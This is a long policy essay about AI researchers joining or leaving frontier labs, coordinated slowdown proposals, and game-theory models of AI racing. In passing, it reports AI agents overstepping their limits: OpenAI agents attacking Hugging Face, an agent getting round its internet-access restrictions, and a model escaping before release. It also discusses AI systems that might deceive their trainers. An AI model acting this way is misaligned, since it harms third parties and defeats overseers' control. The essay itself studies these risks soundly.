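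Anthropic's condition for stopping has become weaker. In 2023 the company planned to commit, in terms outsiders could understand, to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it met safety standards. Only Amodei's promise to stop remains. Anthropic had also warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. It might therefore sincerely intend to stop but not realise in time that it should. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice.

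Anthropic does best on trying to make the inevitability claim false. It has pressed for transparency laws and export controls, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic published that June, called for federal requirements on frontier developers. But in 2024 Anthropic sought changes that softened SB 1047 and then said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei's claim that slowing AI was untenable also can't have helped anyone trying to slow it.

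Anthropic has given a fuller reason than either of the other companies for building AI instead of doing something else. *Core views on AI safety* compares research on large models with research on small ones, but it doesn't compare founding a frontier AI company with what the same people might have achieved as independent researchers, regulators or critics. METR, which tests other companies' models and doesn't train frontier models, helped to develop the kind of safety policy that Anthropic published in 2023. Amodei now names METR as the sort of evaluator that he says every frontier AI company should let in.

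## Two AI researchers who answered differently

People who apply for jobs at Anthropic can decide only whether to join the company, not whether it exists. Joe Carlsmith joined in November 2025, and Jacob Coxon resigned ten months later. Both men thought that AI might kill everyone and that private companies should not be taking that risk.

### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and worked for almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he wrote reports on whether AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them. He left to help design Claude's constitution, which Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* lists as his current work. He had written about his fears long before he had any stake in Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

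In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that. He writes that in a wiser and more coordinated world, nobody would allow any of these companies to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

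He also thinks no company has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising one he could find, and it made him more pessimistic. As he sees it, either the problem turns out to be easier than it looks, or people have to get weaker AI systems to do a huge amount of safety research very quickly, even though those systems might be working against them.

Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger, and that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. He concludes that the only viable justifications for trying to build it now "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways". His case therefore depends more on what others will do than Amodei's does, since Amodei also counts the benefits as a reason to build. Carlsmith adds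 that people can use the argument badly. His example is someone who says that others will build it anyway and wants to be part of the action, which is almost exactly what Musk had said five months earlier.

But Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the inevitability claim. He believes that agreements and enforcement could in principle achieve what he calls capability restraint, where everyone holds off on building superintelligence until they know how to do it safely. He only denies that Anthropic should shut down alone while no such agreement exists.

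He then argues that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share the evidence and support regulation, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would badly damage its business.

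*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives some support to that worry. Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for almost two years and led a research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He still thinks its leaders are sincere, but he argues that people who believe Anthropic is the best company to build AI have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. It disturbed him how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

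### Joining a company that may do harm

Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on whether Anthropic is good for the world. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers more harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. But in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledges that an employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company will probably do harm. He says one person's work can still have the opposite effect, but anyone who claims this about themselves has to allow for bias. He adds that the work may also be wrong whatever its consequences.

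Carlsmith's last complication comes from decision theory. The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had held back. Some philosophers argue that if the other players reason as you do, you should choose as though you were choosing for everyone, because if your reasoning leads you to hold back, theirs will too. On this view, Anthropic should perhaps stop even without an agreement.

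Carlsmith replies that some developers say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic would not be deciding for them by stopping. This answer works well for a company but less well for Carlsmith himself, because the people who reason most like him are other safety researchers deciding whether to join Anthropic. If they all follow his argument, Anthropic gains a great deal of talent that universities, governments and independent evaluators lose. He admits that Anthropic may already employ too many safety researchers and that this is one argument for thinking the company does harm. He accepts adding to the problem because he thinks this particular job suits him unusually well.

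Carlsmith names several things that could make him leave. One strong reason would be if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants to. (Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but not his other writing.) If he came to think that joining was a mistake, he hopes he would admit it and resign. He thinks the most likely reason he would leave is to do more useful work elsewhere. Three months before Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, he also wrote that a time may come when the company should drop out of the race by itself, and that he wished he were more confident it would.

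When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked what conditions would justify dropping out. The reader quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, answering a similar question. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause would achieve, since it might persuade governments to act or just make people laugh and carry on. His answer is sensible, but no outsider could use it to tell when Anthropic should have stopped.

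### The treaty he could have worked for

One critic complained that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, which was to oppose the AI companies and work for an international treaty to restrain them all. The critic thought Carlsmith could be highly effective as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator.

Carlsmith had discussed a general form of this objection. He replied that restraint mostly gains time, so somebody also has to learn how to make AI safe, and that people inside a company can promote restraint by producing credible evidence of danger. But he declined to explain why this job was better than his other options, although he said that much of his uncertainty was about that question. The critic was therefore right that he left out the most important comparison.

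People who favour technical work often say that a treaty is too difficult. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* objects that they apply this standard unevenly, because when safety research faces enormous obstacles, they are enthusiastic about making enormous efforts to overcome them. The same objection can be made against Carlsmith. He thinks the best technical plan is nowhere near good enough, so a treaty doesn't have to look very likely to be worth as much of his time as technical work.

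Other readers asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it was safe. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Carlsmith said he supported the right kind of global ban but hadn't worked out how much public support it should require, and that he might still sign. He has since published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* while working at Anthropic.

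### Why Coxon left

Coxon, a 27-year-old Cambridge graduate from Britain, worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. He resigned on 8 September 2026, after about three years at the two companies.

He wrote in a thread on X (mostly reprinted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*) that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, and that people at Anthropic had but believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

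Coxon's main argument is that the burden of proof falls on those who would build. He argues that rushing to solve alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) during a race "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". A company that thinks building is probably the best option does not meet this standard, which is higher than the test of outcomes. That test favours taking part if doing so lowers the expected harm even slightly.

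There are good reasons for the higher standard. Extinction can't be undone, the people at risk haven't agreed to it, and those making the estimate have money and careers at stake. A defender of Anthropic can answer that stopping alone is also risky, because less careful companies would carry on, and ask why only the builder should need extraordinary confidence. That would be a strong reply if Coxon had asked Anthropic to stop alone. But his better path was for companies and governments to slow down together, and a company can work for that without being certain it will succeed.

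Carlsmith doesn't have extraordinary confidence, or claim to. He could accept Coxon's standard for a company about to build superintelligence and still think it asks too much of one employee who is trying to make the result less dangerous.

Coxon ended by asking his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". They could call for different conditions without resigning. But his question undermines one common use of the inevitability argument, in which an employee treats the race as fixed and considers only how to behave within it. Enough public objections could start the kind of spiral Glover described.

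He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the better-builder claim is weaker than Anthropic thinks.

### What Anthropic's staff and chief executive replied

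Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Carlsmith had named him as someone who was right to work there. He replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. He thought the risk from present models was low. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) prints his reply and one from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher.

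Marks said that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Anthropic's official explanations treat revenue as a means to its mission, so it is unusual for an employee to list commercial incentives as a separate motive. Marks also said that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down, and that he stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

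Amodei told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In the interview, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry. That summary was flattering, since Coxon had written in the thread that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Amodei said his reason for not slowing too much was that "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". He also said he was uneasy about private companies controlling AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

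Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the situation as a trap rather than hypocrisy. Everyone involved seems to believe in the danger, but each thinks that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least. She treats Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's decision to stay as honest responses to this problem. Her account is fair to both men, but the problem she describes arises only when a company stops by itself.

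The blogger paddo is less charitable in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), arguing that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but prescribed the opposite. He notes that Coxon had suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wanted to keep improving them, but more slowly. "The opposite" is too strong, because both wanted the industry to move more slowly than it otherwise would. They disagreed about how much slower, and about whether companies should make that decision.

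### Where they disagree

Carlsmith, Coxon and Hubinger all take the danger extremely seriously, so differences in how they rate it don't explain their different decisions. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that AI companies will race unless an agreement slows them down. Let a be the chance of an agreement, and v the fraction of the risk that it would remove. A researcher can campaign, which raises the chance of an agreement by k, or do safety work inside a company, which removes a fraction f of the risk if the race continues. Campaigning lowers the total risk more if

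k × v > (1 − a) × f.

The size of the risk doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both sides and cancels out. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely should make the same choice as someone who thinks it is 10% likely, if they agree about everything else. In an invented example, an agreement has a 10% chance and would remove three quarters of the risk, while the researcher's safety work would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk from a race. Campaigning is then better if it raises the chance of an agreement by more than 0.012 percentage points.

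The calculation leaves out some things that matter to the two men. Safety research would also be useful after an agreement, and insiders might make one more likely, as Carlsmith argues. But their work may also help the company go faster. Still, the calculation shows that the two men mainly have to work out what one person can achieve inside the company and outside it, which neither of them can measure.

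The prospects for an agreement had also changed between the two decisions. Coxon thought that attacks like the one OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made agreements between American companies more viable. Carlsmith had decided eight months before that attack.

At Stanford on 9 November, Coxon said he might have had more impact by "staying and doing safety research", and that he might go back to an AI company, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Ten days later he told the news agency AFP that there wasn't enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies: "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem" (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He was planning to work for a nonprofit.

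### How replaceable each man was

Coxon's work was probably easier to replace. Several companies employ people who do pretraining, and Anthropic could afford to hire another. Experienced researchers are scarce, so his departure may have delayed its work, but he had been there for only about four months. If he had left quietly, the effect on the race would probably have been tiny.

Coxon protested publicly when he resigned. His first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, and senior people at Anthropic confirmed much of what he said. Whoever replaced him could do the same training work, but would not have made that protest. Unlike Rotblat, he was free to set a public example. It is too early to say how many researchers or legislators he influenced. Amodei published an essay on pacing four days after the resignation, but he may already have been writing it.

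Carlsmith sees being hard to replace as a reason to take the job. Unlike George, he expects to do the intended work better than another person might. If he is right about the work's value, the harder he is to replace, the more good he does by joining.

He takes seriously the argument that the work matters less than it seems, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their constitution, and better instructions won't help if a system ignores them. He replies that a system could also cause a catastrophe while following badly written instructions, that the content of the instructions may affect how reliably a system obeys them, and that a good constitution could make it harder for people to misuse AI to seize power. These replies are reasonable, but they leave the benefit uncertain. A more trustworthy Claude is also likely to attract more customers, which would help Anthropic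 pay for its next model.

Coxon stopped making models more capable, and Carlsmith started trying to make them behave better, so the two decisions are less opposed than they look. Someone could consistently approve of both, or think that Coxon should have stayed at Anthropic and moved to safety work.

### What their pay shows

Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of the shares it had granted him. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. By the day of the share offering in November, most of his former colleagues had become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Coxon hasn't said how many shares he gave up, but he could have kept some by issuing the same warning two months later, and his decision not to wait is good evidence that he meant it.

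He kept his OpenAI shares, however. At Stanford he agreed they were "blood money" and explained that he liked money. A few days later, after people ridiculed him online, he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations. The promise is weaker evidence of sincerity than his resignation, because he made it under pressure. But holding the shares doesn't suggest his warning was false. A slowdown could easily have made them less valuable, so he was arguing against his own financial interest.

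Carlsmith accepted equity. A reader on LessWrong objected that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He said he didn't want to turn down so much money casually, partly because he could donate some of it and partly because he wanted security, freedom and money for his family. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about his role. Another employee replied that friends, status and a stable job probably distorted his own judgement far more than his shares did. That is plausible, but it is a reason to guard against both social and financial pressures.

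Carlsmith's frankness makes it harder to accuse him of hiding a selfish motive. But because he is well paid to do what he says is right, his taking the job is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's leaving.

Neither man's pay is evidence about whether his argument is sound. Coxon would have given up the same shares even if an agreement to slow down had been impossible, and Carlsmith would have accepted the same equity whether his work on Claude prevented a disaster or made no difference.

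## The 2026 calls to slow down together

Coxon wanted AI companies and governments to slow down together, and several companies had already said they would like that too. A developer that promises to slow down if its rivals do risks nothing as long as the rivals don't slow down. In 2026 some rivals began making this offer to each other publicly, so outsiders could start to judge how seriously to take it.

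Anthropic called in June for a way for leading laboratories to slow or pause together. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the company gave few specifics beyond citing treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine.

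### The July letter

On 28 July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 within days, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

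The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. The signers accepted the replaceability claim, but used it as a reason to look for an agreement.

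The employees' open letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz counts this as a strength, because people could sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene. It also meant that signing committed them to little. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

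Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge collapsing, he argued, officials would close it immediately, and the engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could make commuting much better.

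Mowshowitz quotes an unofficial count of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. He noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. The count is little evidence of what the other 96% of employees thought, since they may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

The American government already had some power to hold models back. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models. The signers wanted a way to control how fast companies develop new models in several countries at once, which is much harder.

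### Two games that look alike from outside

Axios described the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, which may be right, but a different game fits most of their public statements equally well. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. The table shows one company's payoff, counting both its profits and its safety, and the other faces the same choices.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
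|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get by slowing down together.

Racing alone might pay only 3, perhaps because the company's owners would also be in danger from an AI that it built in a hurry. The company then wants to slow if its rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let m be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 4m on average, and racing is worth 3m + 2(1 − m), or m + 2, so slowing is better when

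4m > m + 2, which means m > 2/3.

A company that puts the chance at 60% will race, because racing is worth 2.6 and slowing down is worth 2.4. Its rival may be making the same calculation, in which case both will race even though neither wants to.

In an assurance game, a credible promise or a good inspection may be enough to stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking its promise, so an agreement also needs a penalty. With these numbers, a fine worth more than 1 would remove the incentive to race while the other company slows.

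In both games, a company gets more from joint slowing than from joint racing, so endorsing an enforceable agreement doesn't reveal which game it is in or how much it cares about safety. How it acts when it could race undetected would reveal more. If its rival had slowed, a company in the prisoner's dilemma would secretly race for a payoff of 5, while one in the assurance game would keep its promise and get 4. Outsiders rarely learn about this at the time, but it may come out later through an employee, an evaluator or a lawsuit, as OpenAI's early emails did.

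Companies also make this choice repeatedly, which can help. Suppose each round matters a fraction d as much as the one before, and a company that cheats once will face a racing rival from then on. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a company that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so keeping the promise is better if d is above one third. But a company that expects the next few months to decide who controls superintelligence may think later rounds hardly matter. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if companies make it before they think the race is nearly over.

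### Amodei's three steps and the replies

In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately rather than wait for the federal government. A week later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff at a meeting about a voluntary joint pause with rivals.

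Amodei published his first essay on pacing the next day. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that the evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. The second step would need the American government to waive antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei also suggested a limit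 on self-improving AI, modelled on the Cold War talks on nuclear missiles, though he thought this was at the very edge of what was possible.

Infobae criticized Anthropic because its only unilateral promise was to let outside evaluators watch, and it would otherwise keep training as fast as the race required. This fairly described the September plan. But an assurance game needs evaluators more than anything else, because they can tell each company whether its rivals have really slowed down.

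Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Their support is weak evidence of how they would behave. Altman agreed to let evaluators into OpenAI too, which at least committed him to something. Musk had much less to lose, because his company was behind and a slowdown would give it time to catch up.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. He told the laboratories to police themselves without seeking permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He had a point, since a company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to hold back a model it thinks is dangerous. But holding back its own model doesn't protect anyone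 from a rival that releases a dangerous one, or from a model that escapes before release, as OpenAI's agents did.

President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, one of his advisers, argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he truly believed that frontier AI could end humanity. Anthropic's better-builder claim is meant to answer that objection, so Sacks needed to explain why the claim was wrong.

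The Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei was trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. It had some grounds for suspicion, because his plan was to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its supply of chips. The American and Chinese governments nevertheless agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though the agreement did not commit them to slowing down.

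On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and these measures don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. A voluntary agreement to slow down is therefore fragile even in an assurance game. If a company has five rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is 59%. That is below the two-thirds threshold in the example, so the company would race.

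### What the companies did without waiting

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was slowing development and releases because of security and alignment concerns. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

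This shows that a leading company can stop without waiting for its rivals. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would slow down to reduce a danger it shares with them. A company that has lost control of its own agents has good reasons, such as lawsuits and the risk to its own computers, to stop regardless of what others do.

Anthropic went further in November by postponing pretraining of its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also began waiting 14 days before letting a new frontier model help develop later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reported that this wait could get longer. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work, with more than 100 others to follow.

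Amodei said no security incident had caused the training delay, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Some critics suspected Anthropic had missed its schedule and then called the delay a sacrifice. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they don't know when the model would otherwise have been ready. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's prospectus had described the delay in October as a way to protect the model from theft. That is consistent with Amodei's account, but theft would hurt Anthropic's business as well as the public.

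Anthropic also held back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. It had released two powerful models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so by the end of the month it had given up little by waiting. It could also still use unreleased models internally, as it could with Mythos Preview in April.

The 14-day wait addresses that problem, but only slightly. If a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days and can't make progress on the next one without help from the last, waiting 14 days would make each cycle about 12% longer. The real effect is probably smaller, because older models can continue the work in the meantime. Anthropic also exempts safety research from the wait.

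The table compares what three companies did alone with what they wanted from others.

| Company | Did alone | Wanted from rivals or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admitted outside evaluators, delayed training, introduced a 14-day wait, held back new releases | A longer wait for everyone, limits linked to safety, agreements with other countries |
| OpenAI | Paused training, shelved a release, agreed to admit evaluators | Shared limits on how far AI surpasses people |
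| Meta | Delayed a Muse model | No joint slowdown |

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases didn't break any promise, because Hassabis had endorsed slowing down together, not alone. Under that condition, Google can support a slowdown and still keep releasing models as long as there is no joint one.

### The proposals of 30 November

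In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to make rules for all frontier companies, including mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. In the invented example, this wait would lengthen each cycle by 50% to 75%, several times as much as the wait Anthropic adopted. Most of the slowing he proposed therefore depended on legislation.

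Amodei's most ambitious proposal was to let the government stop a company from training a model. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that in September Amodei had considered either limiting the computing power companies spend on making AI more capable or blocking models that passed a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. By November Amodei preferred blocking models, because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

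A limit on computing power would be cruder than Amodei's preferred method but easier to check. His method requires an agency to judge both what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can yet do this reliably, and that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* quotes them and Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, who said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

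Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stricter bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Amodei still opposes a pause, so he is asking for less than some legislators have offered, but refusing to support this bill wouldn't show that he is insincere about pacing.

OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that these limits could rise as safeguards improved, and that the first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build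 superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let companies be careful without losing ground. Parekh found no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement in OpenAI's proposal. Standards without these might work if every leading company is in an assurance game, but if even one is in a prisoner's dilemma, the careful companies would lose ground to it.

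Altman's comments were more conflicted. He wrote that he loved technological acceleration but "I love people more", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. OpenAI was still working on what the July signers feared. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had listed building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, together with finding ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

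### How belief in a race can create one

A company's beliefs about its rival can decide the outcome in the assurance game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is always best. If two companies each think there is a 70% chance that the other will slow, both slow. If a speech or a rumour lowers one company's estimate to 60%, it races, its rival then has good reason to race too, and both will feel that their suspicions were right.

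Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, raised this worry about the United States and China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that American claims about a race to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence that China was pursuing it, and that these claims could help create the race and make cooperation harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same belief among American policymakers, many of whom think whoever first builds something like AGI wins.

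Companies that want to slow down also talk this way. Anthropic has written that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei argues that a secure lead would give American companies time to be careful. But officials in Beijing can't easily tell whether a country wants a lead so it can slow down or so it can win.

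Chinese competition is real, and Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese laboratories released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. But commercial releases don't show how the Chinese government would respond if the United States proposed limits on both countries. In 1950, Truman's advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, without settling how it would respond to a similar proposal.

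Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how distrust can make a race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety takes effort, so a team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A safe win by a rival is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

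Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the best team is ahead of the second by L. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − L. This is worth doing if

s − L > (1 − e) × s, which means s > L / e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety only to L / e before the second team is tempted to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance rises to 50%, and at 0.2 or below the leader can make its AI completely safe.

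This model is bleak for an industry whose leading companies are a few months apart and were often founded because their leaders distrusted one another. It is also very simple, with a single winner and no way for teams to make an agreement. But it gives a reason to reduce hostility even before anyone can enforce a treaty, since a team that is less bothered by losing will take fewer risks to win.

The paper also found that danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because they can see how close the race is. Embedded evaluators could therefore do some harm if they revealed who was ahead. They would do more good by reporting whether each company was keeping its safety commitments.

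### Relief or self-protection

One explanation for the companies' support is that their leaders are frightened and relieved to see a way out. The July signers often sounded this way. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who had little to gain by saying so, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now partly wished they were harder to find.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) offers a less flattering explanation, that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commerce. He argues that Anthropic was ahead, that all its proposals would benefit it, and that they could change if they got in its way. He also doubts that evaluators can be independent without government backing, and compares them to the accountants who were supposed to check Enron. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside will eventually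 apply for jobs there, while the money to pay them equally will come from funders who are deeply invested in the company.

Amodei answered part of this in November by calling for evaluators to have a legal basis, as bank supervisors do. That wouldn't settle who pays them or what they may see. Freedom Bunker reports that METR studied Anthropic's progress that month and that the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic may have had trade secrets to protect, but the public still had to trust the company's account of what that evidence contained.

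If the leaders are sincerely relieved, they should support rules that would end their lead, lobby for those rules in private, and still want the rules after a rival overtakes them. If they are mainly protecting their position, they should prefer rules they already follow, oppose any that could stop their own next model, and lose interest if they fall behind.

Karpf points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does. This fits his explanation, but a company that adopted the tests because it thought everyone should would also want them required. The 60- to 90-day wait is better evidence of sincerity, because it goes far beyond Anthropic's current practice. It would also be especially burdensome for a company that relies heavily on its own models for research. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress came from AI doing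 AI research, according to Freedom Bunker. But the proposal places no burden on Anthropic unless Congress adopts it.

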